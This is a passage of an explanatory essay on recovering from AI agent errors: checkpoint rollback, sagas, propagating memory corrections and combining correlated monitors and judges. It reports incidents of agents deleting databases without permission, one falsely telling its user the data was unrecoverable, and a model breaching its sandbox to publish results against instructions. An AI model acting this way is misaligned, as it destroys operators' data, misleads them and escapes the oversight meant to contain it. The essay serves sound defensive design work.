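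Rollback would not have alerted the controller to the problem, because Monday night's checkpoint of the ledger and the agents' notes looks as healthy as Sunday night's. An evaluator, a supervisor, a peer or, in this case, a supplier who complains has to report the problem. Somebody also has to work out when it began, which is often harder. If the controller assumes it began with the payment instead of the email, she will restore notes that already contain the false account number.

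### From an alarm to a working agent

Her first job is to find the last good state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives some evidence that this is worth the effort. The researchers took failed runs of an agent that operates a computer, had a language model mark the step where each run first went wrong, and let the agent retry from different points. With the same number of retries, the agent succeeded more often when it returned to an earlier state of the run than when it started from scratch. The experiment assumed that the earlier state could be restored perfectly, which may not be possible in a live system.

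Going back a short way can also use little energy. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of recovering from tool failures, such as a service refusing further requests. Compared with choosing the recovery that used the least energy each time, always using the better of two rollback methods would take on average 6.5% more energy per successful goal, always resuming 15.2% more, and always restarting 18.7% more, though some of the differences were within the normal variation between tasks. Failures like these are obvious at once, so the agent needs to repeat only one turn of work. The forged email is harder to recover from because nobody noticed it at the time.

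Next, the controller restores the good state. Before she does, she should pause both agents, or they will keep writing to the files she is replacing. She should also save a copy of the bad state so she can trace what depended on the forgery. The restored notes no longer contain the false account number, but the payment has already gone out and the purchasing agent's contract file is still wrong.

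Tracing is much easier if the harness records the source of every stored item and links every action to the items that justified it, as Ding and colleagues propose. The controller could then list everything that relied on the forged email. Without those links, she can still search for the account number, but she would miss a summary that used the information without quoting it.

Then she has to repair everything on the list, because a partial repair may achieve little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs in which agents made errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. The runs with full recovery may have been easier to begin with, so the repairs may not explain the whole gap. Still, fixing the notes but not the contract file would leave the wholesaler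 open to the same loss.

Finally, the agent has to resume without repeating the fault. The forged email is still in the inbox, and the restored agent has no memory of what went wrong, so it may read the email and copy the number again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore treats what the agent should remember after a rollback as a separate decision from where it should resume. The invoice agent should remember that the email is a forgery and that €4,800 has left the bank, but not that it updated its supplier notes, because the restore has undone that update.

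Agents sometimes undo a good correction later. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected a mistake on one set of tasks later undid the correction, as did 4 of 58 on a second set and 1 of 26 on a third. Even when the harness supplied the corrected state, 20 of 180 runs undid it at least once. Most corrections lasted, but these rates are high enough that someone should check again after the agent resumes.

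The number of agent calls needed for recovery also varies widely between models. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol took 21 calls for one complete recovery, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, took 415. An operator who leaves the repair to a weak agent may pay for many failed attempts.

### How much work a restore loses

Suppose the wholesaler saves a checkpoint every six hours, at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00. The invoice agent copies the false account number at 11:59 on Monday, and the supplier phones 30 hours later, at 17:59 on Tuesday. By then, five checkpoints contain the false number. The last good one is from 6:00 on Monday, so restoring it discards almost 36 hours of work. If the agent had copied the number at 6:01 and the supplier had phoned 30 hours after that, the loss would have been just over 30 hours.

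In general, if c is the time between checkpoints and d is the time between the fault and its discovery, a restore loses between d and d + c of work. A checkpoint from before the fault must also still exist. If the wholesaler kept only the latest four checkpoints, all of them would contain the false number. It needs to keep at least six in this case, and more if a fault could go unnoticed for longer.

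| Time until someone notices | Most work lost, hourly checkpoints | Most work lost, 6-hour checkpoints | Most work lost, daily checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 7 hours | 25 hours |
| 30 hours | 31 hours | 36 hours | 54 hours |
| 28 days | 28 days 1 hour | 28 days 6 hours | 29 days |

If a fault goes unnoticed for 30 hours, more frequent checkpoints don't help much. Saving one every hour instead of every six would reduce the maximum loss by five hours, while noticing the fault within an hour would reduce it by 29. Frequent checkpoints are most useful with a supervisor that reacts quickly, though the loss still includes any delay before someone acts on its alert.

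A full restore would be a poor way to fix the false 5% discount. If nobody notices the error until the end of the month, restoring everything would discard about four weeks of mostly sound work to remove one line from a file. The controller would do better to correct the line and recalculate the payments that relied on it. A full restore makes more sense when the damage is recent and widespread, or when nobody can trace it.

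The 36 hours in the calculation cover only what the checkpoint contains. Suppose the agent correctly paid 40 other invoices during that time. After the restore, the ledger lists all 40 as unpaid, although the bank has sent the money. If the agent simply resumes, it may pay them again.

### Memory, workflows and the outside world

Ding and colleagues separate three operations that people often group as rollback. The first restores the agent's memory to an earlier state, for example by removing the false account number from its notes. The second unwinds a workflow that stopped halfway, such as an order the agent has placed but not paid for. The third reverses an effect in the outside world, such as the €4,800 payment. An operator can often do the first alone, but may need the cooperation of a bank, supplier or customer for the other two.

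Most research has addressed problems other than rollback. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works relevant to agents that keep state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving what an agent had stored, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state became corrupt, or what resources it required. The 27 cover all three operations, so even fewer address reversing outside effects.

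These counts don't cover the whole field, and they depend on how people classified each work. But Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for research on rollback and related subjects, so their search probably didn't cause the shortage. Interest is also growing, from none of the works before 2025 to 9.5% of those from 2026. *SecondChance* and *When to Intervene?* do measure recovery, but mostly from mistakes within a task, with little on repairing a memory that has been wrong for weeks.

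The three operations can also interfere with one another, as with the 40 invoices. Ding and colleagues describe work showing that a restored agent may word a repeated request slightly differently, so the receiving system treats it as new. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a second request for the same payment. The harness should create and store this label, because the agent might invent a new one after the restore. The harness should also keep its record of completed payments outside the checkpoint and give the agent the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

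The harness also needs to record the use of approvals outside the checkpoint. If the controller approved one payment on Monday afternoon and the agent used that approval, a checkpoint from Monday lunchtime contains no record of its use. After a rollback to that checkpoint, the agent could use the same approval again.

### Compensating for what nobody can erase

Database researchers faced a similar problem with long transactions, which could delay other users by keeping the database locked until they finished. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating action. If the saga can't finish, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed transactions in reverse order.

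Suppose the wholesaler also has an agent that sells goods online. It creates an order, charges the customer €600 and emails a confirmation. Then the warehouse reports that the goods are damaged. The agent sends a correction, refunds the money and cancels the order.

| Action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Create the order and reserve the goods | Cancel the order and release the goods | Another customer may have found them out of stock |
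| Charge €600 | Refund €600 | The customer may go several days without the money |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer may already have promised the goods to someone else |

If the charge had failed, the agent would only have needed to cancel the order. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the saga's actions and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are their compensations, the sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁ for the damaged goods and T₁, C₁ for the failed charge. The order is not left half-finished in either case.

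Compensation leaves a history behind. The customer's bank statement shows both a charge and a refund, and she has already read the first email, even if the second one corrects it. An agent should therefore leave the step that is hardest to compensate until last, for example by sending the confirmation only after the charge has gone through. Compensating actions can also fail, such as when a bank rejects a refund, so the harness needs to track unfinished compensations and tell a person if retrying doesn't work.

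Ding and colleagues describe a system by Chang and Geng that applies sagas to plans involving several agents, with checkpoints and separate agents to validate the results. They point out that the system assumes a suitable compensating action exists. After the payment to the forger, the wholesaler can ask the bank to recall the money, but the forger may have withdrawn it. The operator should write down a compensating action for every tool before giving it to an agent. If no reliable compensating action exists, as with payments to new accounts, the check has to come before the action.

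### An undo system under test

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested rollback on agents that repair cloud services, the networks of programs behind large websites. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes matters worse. The first two can only read the system, and only one agent can change it at a time, so that changes that may need undoing don't get mixed up with another agent's.

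Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent then runs a plan of at most 20 commands, and STRATUS compares a severity score from before and after:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service guarantees and L the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each counts. A complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS keeps a repair if the severity μ is no higher afterwards and undoes it otherwise. In one example, the repair agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo agent returns it to 15. Because STRATUS applies this rule to every attempt, a series of failed repairs should never leave the system worse than it started.

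The undo agent keeps a list of changes and mechanically reverses them from newest to oldest. This works only if every change is reversible, so STRATUS blocks destructive commands or converts them into safer ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume.

Chen and colleagues tried three versions on 13 repair problems, all using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
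|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undoing the last attempt | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries after undoing the last attempt | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retries alone solved one more problem, while retries with undo solved seven more. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs tended to damage the system further, so each new attempt started from a worse state. This is good evidence that rollback can help an agent finish its task as well as limit the harm it does. But it comes from 13 problems and one model that is now old, and the system's own developers ran the tests. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, eight of them by restarting failed components, which happened to remove the planted faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on faults that persist in real systems.

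The guarantee also doesn't cover all harm. While severity is at 30, real customers could be unable to use the service, and the later undo doesn't reverse that disruption. STRATUS also detects failed repairs only through the alerts and health checks in its score. A payment to a forger would trigger none of them, so STRATUS would not undo it. Chen and colleagues say that perfect undo remains difficult where actions affect an application's own data or outside systems.

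*SRE-Marathon* (2026) is a more demanding test that puts an agent in continuous charge of a live application, where faults arrive without notice and can overlap. Overlapping faults could cause problems for a system like STRATUS, which can stop its own agents from interfering with one another but can't stop new faults. If an unrelated fault appears during a successful repair, the severity score may rise, and the undo agent would then reverse the repair.

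### Two deleted databases and a public upload

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a database without permission. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent told him that nobody could restore the database, but Replit's checkpoints reversed the deletion. Replit's spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated the answer, and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation.

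Lemkin had a working rollback and could easily have given up on it. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of advice on whether the damage can be repaired. The operator should already know this from practising a restore, and should keep the restore instructions outside the agent's conversation.

In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's database and the backups stored with it. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials during a routine task. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds.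 Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data.

Railway kept these backups inside the volume they were supposed to protect, so deleting the volume deleted them too. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He later confirmed that the data was back.

This kind of accident may not be very unusual. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study of 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents, more than 65% of which happened while the agents were fixing bugs or setting up software. People tend to give agents broad access for these ordinary jobs. At the wholesaler, the invoice agent's credentials should not allow it to delete or overwrite the checkpoints. An up-to-date copy in a separate account would have made Crane less dependent on Railway.

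No backup could undo an unwanted upload to GitHub by a long-running model that OpenAI later paused. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better way to adjust the learning rate. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. But the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the method to GitHub.

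OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cited the method. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI agent that another company was testing on the contest. Claude had built on the result of the first agent's mistake, and OpenAI had no authority over Claude or its work.

The practical harm seems small, since the upload was a useful training method. But if the invoice agent published the suppliers' bank details, deleting the page would be just as ineffective. An executive at Rubrik, a data security company that sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. The two databases could be rolled back because someone inside the firms involved still had a copy to restore, but deleting the upload could not remove the copies made from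 it.

### Corrections that reach every copy

False information can also spread inside the firm. Once the purchasing agent has copied the false 5% discount, a third agent may use it to forecast next year's costs. The harness may condense the month's notes into a summary that includes the discount but not its source. If the controller corrects only the original note, the invoice agent could relearn the mistake from the summary or the purchasing agent.

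Current memory systems seem very poor at applying a correction to everything that depends on it. Ding and colleagues report a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether changes and deletions reach dependent entries. Systems scored 3% on one of its tasks and 1% on another. Ding and colleagues also describe separate work in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name.

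One promising repair method withdraws everything derived from the bad record before it restores anything. The system then rechecks each item and releases it only when all the items it depends on are sound. In the discount example, the system would block the summary and the forecast until somebody had recalculated them. Agents would have less information for a while, but they wouldn't act on the false discount. The method depends on knowing which items were derived from which, and summarizing often destroys that information.

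It is better to keep the original note, mark it as wrong from a certain date, add the correct terms, and stop agents from using the old ones. The controller may later need the note to explain why the wholesaler underpaid a supplier for a month. Sources should also stay attached to conclusions. Ding and colleagues cite a study by Kwon in which an agent whose memory kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than one with an empty memory, because it was confident and could no longer correct itself.

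Even a correction that reaches every agent may not change what they do. In another study that Ding and colleagues cite, agents could recall users' earlier corrections but violated them most of the time. The controller should therefore also change the program that checks payments, so that it rejects the discount whatever the agents remember. For copies held by suppliers' agents, she can only send a correction and ask for confirmation.

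### Written notes and learned weights

All of these repairs work only if somebody can find the mistake. That is fairly easy when an agent learns by writing notes, because the controller can find the line about the discount and change it. Some agents instead learn by adjusting their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The effect of the discount would then be spread across many numbers that also affect other behaviour, with no single line to change.

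Ding and colleagues describe systems that put new learning into small add-on modules and leave the main model unchanged, so an operator can at least confine a bad update to one module. Other systems compress an agent's whole history into a fixed-size memory, and nobody can then remove a single observation from it.

An operator who has kept an older version of the weights can restore it. But this also removes everything useful the model has learned since, and she has to know which version first contained the mistake. She can't find that out by reading the weights, so she would have to test each version with questions about the discount, which requires her to already suspect the discount.

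Removing one learned item while keeping the rest, which researchers call unlearning, is less reliable. Ding and colleagues cite work in which rephrased questions recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. They also cite a theoretical result that the outcome of unlearning depends on the order of the earlier training. None of the systems they reviewed that learn through their weights could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse that update without repeating the whole training history.

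Either kind of learning also makes old test results less useful. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent that retains state changes from week to week, even if nobody announces a change. A January test is therefore weak evidence about the version running in March. Operators should test checkpoints as they save them, because an untested one may be no better than the state they want to roll back from.

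Written notes are a better place than the model's weights for the wholesaler's discounts, account numbers and anything else that may turn out to be wrong. Training could still improve general skills, such as reading badly scanned invoices, where a mistake is less likely to come from a single wrong fact. If the agent learns a supplier's terms through training, the payment program should still look them up in the contract every time instead of relying on the model.

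## How much each further check adds

By now the wholesaler could have a program that compares the ledger with the bank records, a monitor that reads the invoice agent's log, a purchasing agent that holds the contracts, a controller who approves exceptions, and a set of checkpoints. The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how many mistakes it would catch that everything else misses, and its drawbacks include the correct work it would hold up.

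### When two checks count as two roles

Two checks fill distinct roles if they differ in what they see, when they act, what they can do, or what makes them fail.

| Existing check | Proposed addition | What differs | Distinct role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller reads the Friday summary | A second manager reads the same summary | Nothing, unless he knows something she doesn't | No |
| The controller reads the Friday summary | A program compares the ledger with the bank records | What it sees and what makes it fail | Yes |
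| A monitor reads the log after each session | A monitor reads the log during the session and can hold payments | When it acts and what it can do | Yes |
| A monitor reads the log | A monitor built on another company's model reads the same log | Perhaps what makes it fail | Only a test can show |

An operator can establish most of this from the design. The causes of a check's failures are harder to know in advance, and they largely determine how many mistakes another check will catch.

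### Mistakes that both checks miss

Suppose the ledger program misses 30% of faults and the log monitor misses 40%. If the misses are independent, meaning the monitor is just as likely to miss a fault the program missed as any other fault, together they miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of faults.

Now suppose neither can see 20% of the faults, perhaps because a forger has altered a contract file that both rely on. The program's 30% then consists of those 20% plus 10% that it could have caught, which is 12.5% of the visible faults. By the same reasoning, the monitor misses 25% of the visible faults. If these remaining misses are independent, the two checks together miss

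20% + 80% × 12.5% × 25% = 22.5%

This is nearly twice the earlier figure, although neither check has become any worse. The table shows what a third check would do.

| Third check | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| A second log monitor as good as the first, with the same blind spot | 20.6% |
| A log monitor that catches every visible fault | 20.0% |
| A check that misses 60% of all faults, independently of the other two | 13.5% |

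The last check is the worst of the three on its own, but it helps most because it can catch some faults that the others can't detect. Phoning some suppliers, using numbers from old paper records, might be a check of this kind.

The 20% is an invented figure, and real ones are scarce. Wang, Wen and colleagues provide a rough indication of overlap. They used a model to label which of eleven kinds of control would have reached each failure in 95 failed runs. The model selected an independent judge in 74% of runs, a task contract fixed at the start in 67%, a check of the agent's beliefs against its environment in 43%, and human review in 33%. It selected an average of about 3.7 controls per failure, so the controls overlap a lot. Adding the contract to the judge could increase coverage by 0 to 26 percentage points, and the totals don't narrow that range. The labels are also only a model's estimates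 of what might have worked, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

### The price in false alarms

Suppose the wholesaler has three independent checks, each of which catches 70% of faults and rejects 5% of good work. Their combined result depends on how many of them must reject an action to stop it. The last two columns are for an agent that takes 8,000 actions a month, 80 of them faulty.

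| Rule | Faults caught | Good work rejected | Faults caught per month | Correct actions stopped per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 70% | 5% | 56 | 396 |
| Any one of three can stop | 97.3% | 14.3% | 78 | 1,130 |
| Two of three must agree | 78.4% | 0.7% | 63 | 57 |
| All three must agree | 34.3% | 0.01% | 27 | 1 |

If any one check can stop an action, only two faults a month get through, but the controller would need nearly 38 hours a month to release the correct actions that were stopped, at two minutes each. Requiring two checks to agree lets through fewer faults than a single check and takes less of the controller's time, but 17 faults a month still get through.

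Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that an organisation's structure affects both the mistakes its members make and how those mistakes combine. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, then worked out the mathematics for three structures that accept or reject projects. A hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it, which for the wholesaler means that any check can stop a payment. A polyarchy accepts a project as soon as one member approves it, so a payment stops only if every check objects. A committee of n members accepts a project if at least k approve. If each member approves with probability p, the committee accepts with probability

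h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Setting p to 0.95 for correct work and 0.30 for faulty work gives the percentages in the table.

Majority rule is best in their model if the members are equally likely to make either kind of error and a project chosen at random would break even. The wholesaler's case differs because most of its payments are correct and its checks miss faults more often than they raise false alarms. With the figures in the table, letting any check stop an action is better than requiring two to agree only if a missed fault costs more than about 71 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs €5, that threshold is about €355, which is well below a €4,800 payment to a forger and well above a €20 underpayment. The threshold falls when faults are more common. If one in ten payments to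 new accounts were faulty, it would be about 6.5 times the cost of a false alarm. The wholesaler should therefore let any check hold a payment to a new account, but require two objections before stopping routine ledger entries.

The structure also affects how many checks have to run. In a hierarchy, each level examines only what the level below has approved, while every committee member examines everything. Suppose the wholesaler runs its checks one after another and stops once the outcome is certain. With the same figures, it needs an average of 2.84 checks per action if any one check can stop the action, 2.10 if two must agree to stop it, and 1.06 if all three must agree. In the last case the later checks rarely run, which is why following a light check with a thorough one adds so little work.

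Sah (1991) discusses a theorem that unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but points out that this requires infinitely many components, which to an economist means infinite cost. The 1988 model treats each member's error rates as fixed, but a controller who knows that two programs will check a payment after her may look at it less carefully.

The damage from a false alarm varies too. In the BOBA-Bench experiments, random rejections did much less harm when the agent still remembered its work.

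These calculations assume that the checks make independent errors. If the three checks always gave the same verdict, every rule in the table would catch 70% of faults and reject 5% of good work, so two of the checks would add nothing.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

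In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

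Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with other programs.

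They suggested two explanations that also matter for agents. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, faults that survive one check are especially likely to survive a similar one, so an operator can't assume that a check will catch the remaining faults at the same rate as ordinary ones.

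Knight and Leveson's result was contested, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. They had tested one small problem and concluded that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that the method is useless. A larger experiment might not settle the matter for a critical system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently where failures must be extremely rare.

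*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if failures were independent.

| Programs | Expected joint failures | Observed joint failures |
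|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students', but much more often than chance would predict. The almost identical totals in the three languages suggest that the same few hundred inputs caused failures in each, so changing the language probably did little to vary the mistakes. Every program also came from the same specification. Shape of Code says that a shared specification is often suspected of causing shared mistakes, but that no known published study tests this.

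### Errors that language models share

If several models check an agent, their errors may overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

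This can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, or to reject a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. The judges in this study overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. So if the wholesaler uses a cheap model to check a better one, the cheap model will object to some correct work.

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

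κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

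"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Among the models tested, more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

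Two studies from 2026 convert this overlap into a number of independent judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Five judges would be equivalent to about 2.0. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

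The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge 71.8%. On two related tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these questions are ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so checks on invoices might share fewer errors.

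Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two responses. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the leading models, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company.

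Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download; the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% on the same examples, so more independent evidence did not produce the most accurate vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict a panel's accuracy or mean that a smaller panel could replace the full one.

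The pattern also appears outside tests of judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, which are a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Using one after the other brought only small gains.

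These results are strong evidence against counting a panel of models as several roles when the models all read the same material. They are weaker evidence about checks that use different information. None of these studies measured how often a program with bank records and a monitor with the agent's log miss the same fault. Their misses probably overlap less than the panel's, but the altered contract file shows that both could still miss the same kind of fault.

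### Dividing the work in practice

The coding-tool company Cursor tried several divisions of labour while running hundreds of agents on single projects for up to several weeks. Lin described the first in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same one. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Replacing the locks with a simpler system removed that problem, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

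Cursor next separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle started fresh, which helped limit drift. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems.

The company also created an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but removed it because it "created more bottlenecks than it solved". The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. If, for example, 200 workers each finished one change an hour and an integrator needed three minutes per change, it could handle only 20 of those 200 changes each hour. The delay from a check can therefore matter more than the computing it uses, even if the check never raises a false alarm.

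Lin doesn't report how many defects the integrator caught or how many more got through after its removal. The agents' most ambitious project was a web browser with over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that when Cursor announced the browser, its automatic tests were failing and it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison could then open web pages, which were readable but had visible glitches. An integrator might or might not have caught these problems. The case shows that removing a quality check can speed up the work, but it can't show whether Cursor was right to remove the integrator.

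The planted-fault experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues divides correction into four stages: recording what the agent does (monitoring), detecting anomalies, finding the step that caused the fault, and repairing it. Finding the step raised the number of successful runs only from 82 to 84 out of 96 (p = 0.50).

That p-value is what two improvements and no setbacks would give, since two fair coin tosses land the same way half the time. Of the 14 runs that still failed before this step was added, 12 had already done something irreversible, so better repair could fix only two. Finding the cause fixed both, so the p-value doesn't show that the step is useless. Finding the cause also shortened the average run from 12.5 tool steps to 11.2, so its main benefit here may have been less work.

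Every version in the experiment had the same monitoring, so the results don't show what monitoring adds. Wang, Pei and colleagues added the other stages in a fixed order, so how much each one appears to add may depend on that order.

### Removing one role at a time

The ledger program and the log monitor with the 20% blind spot show how much the order of installation can matter. If the wholesaler installs the program first, it catches 70% of faults, and the monitor then adds 7.5 percentage points. If the monitor comes first, it catches 60%, and the program adds 17.5 points.

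An operator who already has both the program and the monitor can measure what each one adds by running the complete system on a set of faults, then running it again on the same faults with one of them switched off. Without the program, the share of missed faults would rise from 22.5% to 40%. Without the monitor, it would rise to 30%. The program therefore reduces missed faults by 17.5 percentage points and the monitor by 7.5, regardless of which was added first.

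Testing checks by removing one at a time can undervalue those that duplicate each other. With two log monitors, the system misses 20.6% of faults, and removing either monitor raises this by only 1.9 points. An operator might conclude that neither is useful and remove both, which would raise it by 9.4 points. After testing checks individually, the operator should therefore also test removing similar ones together.

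The opposite can happen when roles depend on each other. In the MA-Mesh experiments with all three kinds of planted fault, removing peer review lowered accuracy by 32 points, and removing the replacement of failed agents lowered it by 46. These losses add up to more than the complete system's accuracy of 49.8%, because each part achieved little without the other. Rollback and detection should show the same pattern.

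The wholesaler should run these tests on a copy of its systems, because switching off a real safeguard could let a real payment through. For each version, it should record the faults that remained, their cost, the correct work that was held up, and the time staff spent. A role that catches only one fault may still be worth keeping if that fault is the €4,800 payment.

Small tests can't measure small benefits. If adding a role changes the outcome for only five faults, all for the better, chance would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. With six faults, the figure is about 3%, below the usual 5% limit. If a check catches an extra 2% of faults, the wholesaler would therefore need to plant about 300 faults to expect six extra catches.

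One set of runs is enough to measure what each check adds if the checks only give verdicts. Each check can record its verdict on every action without stopping anything, and the wholesaler can then calculate what any combination would have caught under any voting rule. This doesn't work for rollback or for a supervisor that redirects the agent, because both change what the agent does next.

The results also go out of date. Anthropic's evaluator stopped being worth running on easier tasks after a model upgrade, so the wholesaler should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. Planted faults leave out the mistakes nobody thought of, and these are likely to include the checks' shared blind spots. When a supplier or customer reports a real mistake, the controller should record which checks had a chance to catch it and add the mistake to the next test.

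## Who should hold each role, and which roles must be kept apart

Tests can show which checks are worth running, but the wholesaler must still choose who runs them. Suppose the controller wrote the invoice agent's instructions and earns a bonus when no items remain unmatched at month-end. She can see the whole ledger, but she is a poor judge of the write-offs because she gains by accepting them.

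### What each holder knows, wants and can do

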